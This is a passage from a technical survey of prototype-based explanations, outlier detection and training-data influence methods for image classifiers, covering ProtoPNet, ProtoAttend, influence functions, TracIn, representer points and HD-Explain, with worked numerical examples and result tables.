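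This procedure tries very few candidates. LSUN training ran for at most 60 epochs, with 30 replacements in each, so at most 1,900 of the 80,000 images served as prototypes. A rare kind of bedroom could easily have no prototype, so a query of that kind might look novel even though the training data contains similar images. A search through all the training images would find them.

Training time also grows with K. With 500 prototypes, a student using Head III-B took 44 to 45 minutes per epoch on a data set of car photographs, compared with 5 to 6 minutes for the teacher on a less powerful processor.

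### Heatmaps, and a test that removes the most relevant regions

A prototype shows which image the query resembles but not how the two are alike. Chong and colleagues add a heatmap over the query and another over the prototype. They compute both heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the class score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the layer's inputs according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. Positive shares count as evidence for the predicted class and negative shares as evidence against it.

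In one example from PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, the student wrongly predicted "no tumour" for an image with a few faint nuclei that were probably cancerous. The heatmap was almost black over those nuclei but bright over the surrounding tissue and some immune cells, which the most similar "no tumour" prototype also contained. A pathologist could see from this that the prediction was based on the wrong cells.

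Chong and colleagues compared heatmaps across networks by destroying regions of each image, most relevant first, and tracking the score of the predicted class. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap identified regions the prediction depended on. They used 1,000 LSUN images and 1,000 PCam images.

On LSUN, the score fell most steeply for Head III-B, and the teacher's heatmaps did better than Head I's. On PCam, Head III-B led for the first five steps, but then the teacher and Head II-B overtook it. Chong and colleagues suggest that attention helps when images contain many different objects, which tissue samples do not.

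The test has a weakness that matters especially for outlier detection. An image with destroyed regions is unlike the training data, so a network that is more sensitive to damage will also show a steeper fall. Comparing each curve with one from the same network for regions destroyed in random order would separate the two effects.

Chong and colleagues also propose ways to judge whether the displayed prototypes are enough. A user could require that they account for, say, 90 percent of the prediction. Alternatively, a set is too small if dropping its least similar prototype would change the predicted label.

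### The outlier score and its results

The outlier score uses the same similarities that select the prototypes for display. If $u_1,\dots,u_{k'}$ are the k′ highest similarities between the query and any prototypes, regardless of class, the score is

$$o=1-\frac{1}{k'}\sum_{k=1}^{k'}u_k$$

With k′ = 3, a query with similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.81 has a mean similarity of 0.87 and an outlier score of 0.13. A query with similarities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.32 has an outlier score of 0.63. The training loss has no term for outliers.

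On LSUN, the students were between 82.5 and 83.5 percent accurate, compared with 80.1 percent for the teacher, 76.8 percent for a support vector machine and 82.5 percent for ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network that compares parts of images. With 3,000 test images, chance could explain the differences among the students but probably not their lead over the teacher. Other published systems have exceeded 90 percent on LSUN, so the teacher was a modest baseline.

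On the first 50 of the 196 car models in Stanford Cars, the teacher was 70.0 percent accurate, Head I 72.1 percent, Head II-B 70.7 percent and Head III-B only 60.6 percent. Chong and colleagues attribute Head III-B's low accuracy to overfitting, since the cars look alike and this head has more parameters. Giving every region equal attention raised its accuracy only to 61.4 percent, so the attention weights can't be the main cause.

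For outlier detection, they mixed normal test images with three kinds of outlier: photographs of flowers (for LSUN only), test images with random strokes drawn on them, and test images with altered colours. They compared the students with four detectors:

- The simplest uses the teacher's highest class probability and treats low values as a sign of an outlier.
- Isolation forest looks for points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest.
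- Generalized ODIN adds layers to the teacher that produce a better confidence score.
- Outlier exposure fine-tunes the teacher on one kind of outlier, and the test then uses a different kind.

The table gives the AUROC for each, with k′ = 20 for the students. A range means that outlier exposure had two possible training sets.

| Detector | LSUN flowers | LSUN strokes | LSUN colours | PCam strokes | PCam colours | Cars strokes | Cars colours |
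|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.934 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.760 | 0.789 |
| Isolation forest | 0.678 | 0.687 | 0.482 | 0.723 | 0.580 | 0.874 | 0.854 |
| Generalized ODIN, teacher fixed | 0.992 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.503 |
| Generalized ODIN, teacher fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.466 | 0.529 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.911–0.949 | 0.663–0.679 | 0.653–0.710 | 0.561 | 0.703 | 0.851 | 0.998 |
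| Student, Head I | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.852 | 0.574 | 0.358 | 0.808 | 0.859 |
| Student, Head II-B | 0.984 | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.394 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Student, Head III-B | 0.906 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.631 | 0.249 | 0.661 | 0.931 |

The students did best on LSUN, where Head I nearly matched generalized ODIN on flowers and had the highest AUROC on altered colours. Head II-B detected strokes best there, as the simplified example suggested. On the other two data sets, isolation forest, a much simpler method, detected strokes better than every student.

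Most of these outliers are artificial. Images with drawn strokes or shifted colours look more like the result of a damaged file or faulty camera than like unfamiliar objects. Only the flowers are photographs of a different subject, and they differ so much from rooms and buildings that the teacher's class probability already detects them with an AUROC of 0.934. None of the tests used mislabelled training images, so the results apply to novel inputs, not to atypical training examples.

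The comparisons also can't show how much of the students' success comes from training with prototypes and how much from using similarities of any kind. For ProtoPNet and the support vector machine, Chong and colleagues used the highest class probability to detect outliers, although both models also compute similarities. They didn't test neighbour distance in the teacher's own features.

Chong and colleagues acknowledge that the head with the best heatmaps was not the best outlier detector. On LSUN, Head III-B had the best heatmaps but detected flowers less well than the teacher's class probability did. Head I had poor heatmaps but detected flowers best among the students. On Stanford Cars, Head III-B was the least accurate classifier but the best student at detecting altered colours. A head chosen for its accuracy or explanations may therefore detect outliers poorly.

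### How many similarities to add up

On the PCam images with altered colours, the AUROC for Head III-B was 0.329 with only the most similar prototype, 0.249 with the top 20 and 0.224 with all 40. These values are well below 0.5, so the altered images usually received lower outlier scores than the normal ones. Reversing the score would turn 0.224 into 0.776, but a user without examples of the outliers would have no reason to reverse it.

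For the other heads, the number of prototypes made a large difference. With Head II-B, using all prototypes instead of only the top one raised the AUROC on altered PCam images from 0.377 to 0.823 but lowered it on altered car images from 0.810 to 0.265. Chong and colleagues present the score as a way to avoid setting hyperparameters for outlier detection, but the number of prototypes used, k′, is itself a hyperparameter, and its best value on one data set can be the worst on another.

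Summing all the similarities can fail when most prototypes belong to other classes, as in Stanford Cars, where 490 of the 500 prototypes belong to a different class from any given normal query. Suppose a normal image has a similarity of 0.9 to the ten prototypes of its class and 0.1 to the others, while a novel image has a similarity of 0.3 to all 500. With k′ = 10, the outlier scores are 0.10 for the normal image and 0.70 for the novel one. With k′ = 500, they are about 0.88 and 0.70, so the normal image gets the higher outlier score. This problem is much smaller in PCam, which has only two classes, so half of its prototypes belong to the query's own class.

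Pruning prototypes can change outlier detection substantially while barely affecting accuracy. When Chong and colleagues removed the 30 percent of prototypes with the lowest importance weights and fine-tuned the networks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on LSUN and PCam. The detection AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.948 for Head III-B on LSUN flowers, with k′ = 20, but fell from 0.820 to 0.584 for Head I on altered PCam images, with all prototypes.

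### Other ways to use prototypes

Prototypes can also summarise a data set without any classifier. MMD-critic, a method that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced, picks prototypes and also "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of points are. To find criticisms, one can compare a point's average similarity to the n data points with its average similarity to the m prototypes:

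$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,p_j)$$

For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the running example, we can define the similarity of two points as $e^{-d}$, where d is the distance between them. Choosing two prototypes one at a time to minimize the discrepancy at each step gives x = 3 and then x = 1. At the remaining points, g is 0.01 at x = 2, 0.10 at x = 4 and 0.20 at x = 10. The suspicious point, x = 10, has the largest value, so it is the first criticism. MMD-critic thus covers atypical training examples, which the tests of the student network left out. In this example g doesn't depend on labels, though, so it would flag x = 10 even if that point's label were correct, just as leverage does.

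*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) chooses different prototypes for each query. An attention mechanism compares the query with a large database of training examples and gives each one a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The model predicts from the weighted average of the examples' features. The confidence score is the total weight of the examples whose label matches the prediction. If examples labeled cat, cat and dog have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction "cat" has a confidence of 0.8.

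Arık and Pfister tested two ways of weighting training examples on CIFAR-10. Softmax, the standard method, spread the weight so widely that it took 1,453 examples to reach 90 percent of the total for the median query. Sparsemax, which sets most weights to exactly zero, reduced that number to 14, and an extra penalty reduced it to 3. Accuracy was 91.97 percent for an ordinary network, 91.69 percent with softmax, and 91.26 percent with sparsemax and the penalty.

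However, Arık and Pfister used softmax to detect novel inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.838. They note that confidence scores work better with more prototypes, since there are more labels that could differ. As with nearest neighbours, explanation and detection need different numbers of examples.

ProtoAttend's weights always sum to 1, so its confidence can be high even if nothing in the database resembles the query. The credibility score of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors can also be high in this case. The student network's cosine similarities can all be low at once, so they are better suited to recognising a query unlike anything in the training data.

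Relying on a few examples also made ProtoAttend somewhat less sensitive to wrong labels, though it doesn't identify which examples are mislabelled. At a label-noise level of 0.8 in the CIFAR-10 training data, ProtoAttend was 60.5 percent accurate, compared with 57.0 percent for an ordinary network. The main drawback is slower training, which took 4.45 times as long as usual on CIFAR-10. Each training step used 1,024 candidate examples, whereas the student network for LSUN had 100 prototypes.

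ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018), compares parts of images. Each class has several prototypes, often ten, and each prototype is a learned feature vector. The similarity between a prototype and a region of the query at distance d is

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small positive number. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9 if ε is negligible. The network takes the best-matching region for each prototype. Near the end of training, each prototype moves to the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so that the network can display the corresponding patch. A bird identification might then rest on the resemblance between the query's head and the head of a particular albatross.

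ProtoPNet's explanations are more specific than those based on whole images, but its prototypes can be repetitive. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that ProtoPNet often compares mostly the same part of the object, and proposed a method that produces more varied prototypes.

### Similar to the network, but not to a person

The phrase "this looks like that" implies that two patches with similar features also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used ProtoPNet and photographs of 200 bird species to test whether this is true, and whether patches that look similar to people also have similar features.

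To find patches that the network would match but people would not, they started with a photograph in which the network had matched a bird's head to a head prototype. They added noise too faint for people to notice, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, and adjusted it to raise the prototype's similarity to another region and lower its similarity to the head. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had before they added the noise. The species prediction was still correct, so the output gave no hint of a problem.

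A larger test with 200 photographs involved attempts to move any of the five most similar prototypes to an arbitrary region. At least one attempt succeeded for 99.5 percent of photographs with one encoder and 93.0 percent with another.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species. The networks were 80 to 82 percent accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 percent accurate on the originals. They had evidently learned to use compression artefacts as a clue to the species. The displayed prototypes did not reveal this, because people see little difference between a patch with artefacts and one without them.

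The JPEG result is more worrying for ordinary use because it doesn't require an attack on the network. For example, hospitals often use different scanners, and a network could learn to associate a scanner with a diagnosis. The prototypes would show similar-looking tissue, so a doctor would have no reason to doubt them.

For outlier detection, the same sensitivity isn't obviously a fault. An uncompressed image differs from the compressed ones the network learned from, and a low similarity is a useful warning of that even if no person can see the difference. Crafted noise threatens both explanation and outlier detection. If noise can raise the similarity between a head prototype and a stomach, it might also make a novel input look familiar. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, but the student network of Chong and colleagues also computes its similarities from an encoder's features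 and has no evident protection.

Training on altered images can reduce both problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on images with adversarial noise, the success rate of the attack fell from 99.5 to 34.0 percent for one encoder and from 93.0 to 27.0 percent for the other. However, accuracy on normal images fell by about 20 percentage points in both cases, which few users would accept. For the JPEG problem, compressing random training images from all species returned accuracy on the original test photographs to 76 to 78 percent, close to that of networks trained without compression. The similarities also became more stable, though not completely stable. This remedy requires knowing about the artefact in advance. Later work has made some progress on adversarial noise, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training examples improve the robustness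 of prototype networks for text.

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful because it reveals a mismatch with human judgement. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes a prototype network that misclassified a text after a small change turned "saint" into "street". After the change, the two most influential prototypes were associated with places rather than people and organisations, which explained the error. This depends on a person being able to see what the new prototypes have in common, so it wouldn't have helped with the JPEG artefacts.

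Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution with prototype explanations where people can't easily spot a bad match, as in medical imaging, though they don't dispute that such explanations are generally useful. Heatmaps are at best a partial safeguard, because they show which pixels the similarity came from but not which property of those pixels produced it. Dreyer (2024) goes further in *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* by describing prototypes through concepts. For a photograph classified as a flamingo, the method can show that the prediction relied more or less than usual on concepts such as feathers, red colour or water, and can flag the photograph as an outlier.

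### Newer prototype detectors

Unlike the student network, several prototype networks from 2025 and 2026 have outlier detection as a training goal. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shapes the feature space from the start so that unknown inputs can be distinguished from known ones. It also reconstructs images from their features to show users what the network has extracted. This requires a decoder, the component that failed for ProtoDNN on LSUN, so the quality of the explanations depends on how well the decoder reconstructs complex images.

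*ProtoX-AD* (2026) applies a similar idea to time series, such as sensor readings. During training, it transforms normal series in various ways and learns prototypes for each transformation. It explains a new series by showing the nearest prototype, decoded into a readable curve. If that prototype belongs to a particular transformation, it also suggests what kind of anomaly the series contains.

Other recent work focuses on detection and on the number of prototypes. That number also affected the student network, where Head III-B became much less accurate on LSUN with 150 prototypes. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds and removes prototypes during training according to the complexity of the data. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that existing detectors wrongly assume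 the same fixed structure for every class, which makes prototypes collide.

*DynProto* (2026) builds prototypes of the outliers themselves. While the classifier is in use, the method stores suspicious inputs by predicted class, groups similar ones and combines each group's features into a prototype. Until it has stored enough inputs, it relies on another detector. These prototypes could help recognise a recurring kind of outlier, but they can't show which training examples a prediction depends on, because they come from inputs that arrived after training.

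## Influence functions and gradient tracing in neural networks

Prototypes do not show how a prediction would change if one photograph were missing from the training data, and retraining a large network without each photograph in turn is too slow. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates this change from a single trained network using the influence function, a derivative from robust statistics.

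### From a small extra weight to a change in loss

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize R. Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best parameters shift by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient is zero:

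$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

For a small shift, the first term is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta$, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. But $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. The gradient in the second term also changes a little with Δ, but ε multiplies that change and makes it negligible. This leaves $H\Delta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and so

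$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The final step carries this shift over to the query q. Its loss changes by the product of its own gradient and Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

$$I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the estimated change in the query's loss is −I(z, q)/n.

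Sign conventions for influence scores differ, which causes confusion. Under Koh and Liang's definition, a positive score means that extra weight on the training example would raise the query's loss, so the example is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction. A list ranked by score can therefore put the most helpful examples at the top or the bottom, depending on the convention.

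The derivation needs $\hat\theta$ to be a minimum and H to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks often satisfy neither condition, because training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. A direction with a curvature of −0.001 would enter the inverse Hessian as −1,000, which is very large and has the wrong sign. Koh and Liang add a damping constant to the curvature in every direction. With their value of 0.01, the −1,000 becomes about 111. Damping makes the formula usable but also changes what it estimates. For large networks the Hessian is too big to invert directly, so programs approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

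The loss also has to be smooth. Support vector machines use a loss with a kink, and its second derivative doesn't depend on how close an example is to the kink. The formula considerably overestimated the influence of examples near the kink until Koh and Liang replaced it with a narrow curve.

Koh and Liang's hospital example shows that influence scores can help explain errors that are hard to anticipate from a model's coefficients. A logistic regression used 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger ones. But for a randomly chosen child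 whom the model got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

Influential examples don't have to resemble the query. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image network to distinguish dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. The model represented these very differently from the fish, so a search for similar images would have missed them.

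### Why the estimate fails for remote examples

The five-point regression satisfies every assumption, and the formula still fails badly for its outlier. At x = 10, the label is 4 and the fitted value is 4.48, so the gradient is (0.96, 9.6) for the intercept and slope. The Hessian of the average loss is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&8\\8&52\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian and dividing by n = 5 gives an estimated change of −0.134 in the intercept and +0.058 in the slope when the point is removed. The estimated line is then y = 1.55 + 0.34x, while the actual line through the other four points is y = x.

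At x = 3, these shifts change the prediction by 0.038 instead of 0.48. This is the same underestimate that earlier caused the most influential example to be ranked last.

The error arises because the formula uses the Hessian of all five points, including the curvature that is lost when the fifth point is removed. That point supplies most of the curvature with respect to the slope. Taking the same step with the Hessian of the remaining four points gives the exact changes, −1.68 and +0.72. For least squares, *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for updating an inverse matrix after a small change, to show that this correction amounts to the division by 1 − h that the derivative leaves out.

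Researchers had widely regarded influence functions as accurate for linear models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. The influence formula omits a factor that differs between examples, so its estimates can rank them in the wrong order. The paper proves that when one example has higher leverage than another, there exist labels and a query for which the formula fails to rank the most influential example first. The estimates can correlate highly with the true effects overall and still be badly wrong for a few extreme examples, which are the ones outlier detection is meant to find.

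In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each influence estimate by 1 minus the example's leverage, a correction that ordinary influence functions omit. For logistic regression, this leverage also depends on how uncertain the model's prediction is. They tested the method on classifiers for images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples and refitting the model each time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the refitted results.

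The two versions agreed when there were far more examples than parameters, or when strong regularization (a penalty on large parameters) supplied most of the curvature. They differed most when there were about as many parameters as examples, or more. In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a wrongly labelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training data. Ordinary influence functions again underestimated the effect of removing it.

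These experiments trained only a logistic regression on fixed feature vectors. In that model, each example affects the Hessian in a single direction, so the correction takes little computation. In a whole network, the equivalent correction could require a separate Hessian inversion for every training example.

Rescaling also can't fix scores computed one example at a time when the data contain near copies. Hu and colleagues show that removing all c copies of a point, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For the duplicated point at x = 10, each copy has a leverage of 0.479 and the ratio is 25, so even adding the exact effects of the two copies gives less than a tenth of their joint effect.

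### Adding up the effects of training steps

TracIn avoids the Hessian by tracking how the query's loss changes during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal version that measures this loss before and after every training step. If each step uses one example, the change in loss is attributed to that example, with a fall counted as positive and a rise as negative. The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

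The ideal version requires knowing the query before training starts. To avoid this, TracIn estimates the change from gradients. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so the query's loss falls by about η times the inner product of the two gradients. (An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.) Replaying every step would still be impractical, so TracIn uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that the training program saved along the way:

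$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

Training examples with positive scores are called "proponents" because they reduced the query's loss, and those with negative scores are called "opponents" because they increased it. The formula treats each example as if training visited it once per checkpoint, with a constant step size between checkpoints.

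Suppose we train the straight line by gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 and save two checkpoints. The line predicts 0 everywhere at the first checkpoint, and the second is the fitted line, 1.68 + 0.28x. At the first checkpoint, the gradient is (−6, −18) for the query x = 3 with label 3 and (−8, −80) for the training example at x = 10. Their inner product is 48 + 1,440 = 1,488, which we multiply by the step size to get a contribution of 1.488 to the score.

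| Training example | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +0.048 | −0.007 | +0.041 |
| x = 2 | +0.168 | −0.003 | +0.165 |
| x = 3 | +0.360 | +0.009 | +0.369 |
| x = 4 | +0.624 | +0.030 | +0.654 |
| x = 10 | +1.488 | −0.029 | +1.459 |

The outlier is the strongest proponent, even though removing it would improve the prediction at x = 3. Early in training the line was far too low everywhere, and a step on any of the five examples would have raised it. The outlier is an opponent only at the second checkpoint, when the gradients are too small to affect the total score much. TracIn includes improvement that the other examples could have produced without the outlier, which a leave-one-out score does not count.

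When two training examples are near copies, the leave-one-out score can be close to zero for each, whereas TracIn assigns influence to both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for finding where the model learned something, but someone deciding whether to delete a single example needs the leave-one-out effect.

On a network for handwritten digits, the gradient estimates for individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. A single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the full step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint, because the loss had flattened by the end. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

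TracIn also scales to ImageNet if it uses only the last layer. The opponents of a correctly classified church image included castles, which the model might plausibly confuse with churches. For a chameleon image, they included another lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit.

### Writing the output as a sum over training examples

Representer points explain the network's output instead of its loss. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, obtain an exact sum over training examples, like the one a support vector machine provides, by adding a penalty to the last layer. Let f be the feature vector that enters this layer and Θ the layer's parameters, so that the class scores are Θf. Training minimizes the average loss plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of Θ. When the gradient with respect to Θ is zero, the pull of the penalty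 exactly balances the pull of the data, which means that

$$\Theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i f_i^\top,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial(\Theta f_i)}$$

Multiplying by the query's feature vector turns the class scores into $\sum_i \alpha_i\,(f_i\cdot f_q)$. Each term is a similarity between a training example and the query, multiplied by a weight that doesn't depend on the query.

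With the usual classification loss, an example's weight for its own class is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives its label. If n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the weight is 0.005 when p = 0.9 and 0.04 when p = 0.2, so the examples the model fits worst have the largest weights. The weight is negative for every other class, so an image labelled "zebra" counts against "antelope" for any query with similar features.

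Yeh and colleagues used negative weights to help explain a recurring error. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest evidence against "antelope" included the same four training images, which showed antelopes with other animals but had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant".

Representer values don't use the query's loss, so they also work when the model is very confident. When the loss is flat, the query's gradient vanishes, and influence functions give every training example a score of exactly zero. This happened for more than 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 queries that Yeh and colleagues examined, but representer values still ranked the training examples for those queries.

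Most trained networks don't satisfy the balance condition, so the method first retrains the last layer with the penalty to imitate the original outputs. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) object in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that the method then explains the modified network, not the original. When they varied the penalty's strength, the top three training examples for the same CIFAR-10 image changed. Yeh and colleagues had found a correlation of almost 1 between the outputs of the original and modified networks, but similar outputs evidently don't guarantee similar explanations.

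Sui and colleagues also found that the explanations describe a class more than an individual query. Four different test images of the same predicted class received the same three training images, in the same order. Feature vectors within a class tend to be alike at the last layer, so their similarities to a query vary too little to outweigh the differences in weight. Suppose the examples with weights of 0.04 and 0.005 have similarities of 0.7 and 0.95 to a query. Their contributions are 0.028 and 0.005. For another query the similarities might be 0.6 and 1.0, and the first example would still contribute more. The four images that recurred for all 12 antelopes fit this pattern, though in that case the repetition was informative.

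Their alternative needs no penalty. It moves the last layer's parameters one small step away from the trained values, in the direction that increases the loss, and then works out how a single correction based on the Hessian would bring them back. That correction is a sum over training examples:

$$\Theta\approx\Theta^*-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\Theta^*)$$

Θ* denotes the shifted parameters, and the Hessian and gradients are those of the last layer, evaluated at Θ*. Multiplying by the query's feature vector divides the original network's output among the training examples. "Local Jacobian expansion" refers to this approximation of the gradient near the trained parameters.

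The new method returned different examples for different queries of the same class. In the case that Sui and colleagues display, changing the size of the initial step from 0.0005 to 0.01 did not alter the top three. But the method is mostly a return to influence functions. The starting term, Θ*, contributes equally to every training example's score, so it can't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on each example's gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian, as in Koh and Liang's formula. For one of the images in the comparison, the two methods chose the same three training examples in the same order.

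### Gradients with respect to the input

HD-Explain doesn't ask how an example affected the parameters. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, use a statistic that measures how badly a set of data points fits a probability distribution. It averages a score over all pairs of points, and HD-Explain uses the score for a single pair, a training example and the query, as its attribution score:

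$$\kappa(a,b)=k\,(s_a\cdot s_b)+s_b\cdot\nabla_a k+s_a\cdot\nabla_b k+\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_a\nabla_b k)$$

The kernel k measures the similarity of the two data points, each an input with its label. For a query, the label is the predicted class. The vector s describes how the model responds to a data point. It combines the log-probabilities of all the classes with the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the input pixels.

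The first term is high when two points are similar and the model also responds to them similarly. The middle two terms compare the model's response to one point with the direction in which the kernel changes. The last term depends only on the data and, with the default kernel, increases with the raw similarity of the two points.

Storing s for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,082 numbers, one for each of the 3,072 pixel values and ten classes. A full parameter gradient for ResNet-18, the network used in the experiments, has about 11 million. To get this saving, HD-Explain simplifies the theory by treating the training inputs as uniformly distributed and the class labels as continuous. Sarvmaili and colleagues defend both simplifications for retrieving examples but not for other uses of the statistic.

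The main comparison tested whether each method could retrieve a training image when given a copy with faint noise added. Over more than 300,000 trials, HD-Explain succeeded in over 80 percent of cases, while influence functions, TracIn and representer points succeeded in at most 10 percent. The older methods also returned many of the same images for different queries. Only 10 to 50 percent of the examples they returned were distinct, compared with a substantially higher share for HD-Explain.

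The test favours HD-Explain in two ways. HD-Explain could use the whole network, while the memory needed for gradients limited influence functions and TracIn to the last layer. More fundamentally, retrieving the original of a slightly noisy image tests similarity, and an influence score need not rank the original first, as the training example at x = 3 showed in the regression. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels should do well at this test, but the comparison didn't include one.

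The results for distinct examples are better evidence of a weakness in the older methods, because an explanation that hardly changes between queries explains little about any one of them. But returning distinct examples doesn't by itself show that a method explains predictions well, since picking training images at random would also return mostly distinct ones.

HD-Explain's hit rate fell when Sarvmaili and colleagues flipped the images horizontally instead of adding noise. A flip leaves the subject unchanged but moves most of the pixels. A version that compares last-layer features was less affected. They also found that the full version tends to select images with the same colours, background and object position, so a user may see an image that looks very similar but has little to do with why the model made its prediction.

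### The common inner product

Each of these scores is an inner product between a representation of the training example and one of the query. Sarvmaili and colleagues cite earlier work by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar that treats the parameter-based methods as special cases of one family. HD-Explain's score is also such an inner product, although its kernel defines the representation only implicitly.

| Method | Training example | Query | Weighting of directions |
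|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Loss gradient after training | Loss gradient after training | Inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Loss gradients at checkpoints | Loss gradients at checkpoints | Equal, scaled by step size |
| Representer points | Last-layer features times error | Last-layer features | Equal |
| Local Jacobian expansion | Last-layer gradient near the trained parameters | Last-layer features | Inverse Hessian |
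| HD-Explain | Input, input gradient and class probabilities | The same | Set by the kernel |

The connection with nearest neighbours is easiest to see at the last layer, where an example's loss gradient is its feature vector multiplied by its prediction error. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the similarity of the features times the similarity of the errors. Without the errors, only the similarity of the features remains.

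Koh and Liang used a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to test what each part of the influence formula contributes. Without the training example's error, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model fitted well. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a 7 and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the harmful images were 7s.

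For the five points, weighting by the inverse Hessian reverses the order of similarity. Each point has the feature vector (1, x). The plain inner products of the query x = 3 with the training examples at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 31, so the most distant example appears the most similar. The weighted inner products are entries of the hat matrix, and they fall steadily from x = 1 to x = 10.

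## Self-influence as a detector of mislabelled and atypical training data

Each of these inner products can also compare a training example with itself, which gives the example's self-influence. According to influence functions, leaving z out of training should raise the loss on z by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

TracIn instead adds up the squared lengths of the example's gradient at the checkpoints, each multiplied by the step size:

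$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\|\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\|^2$$

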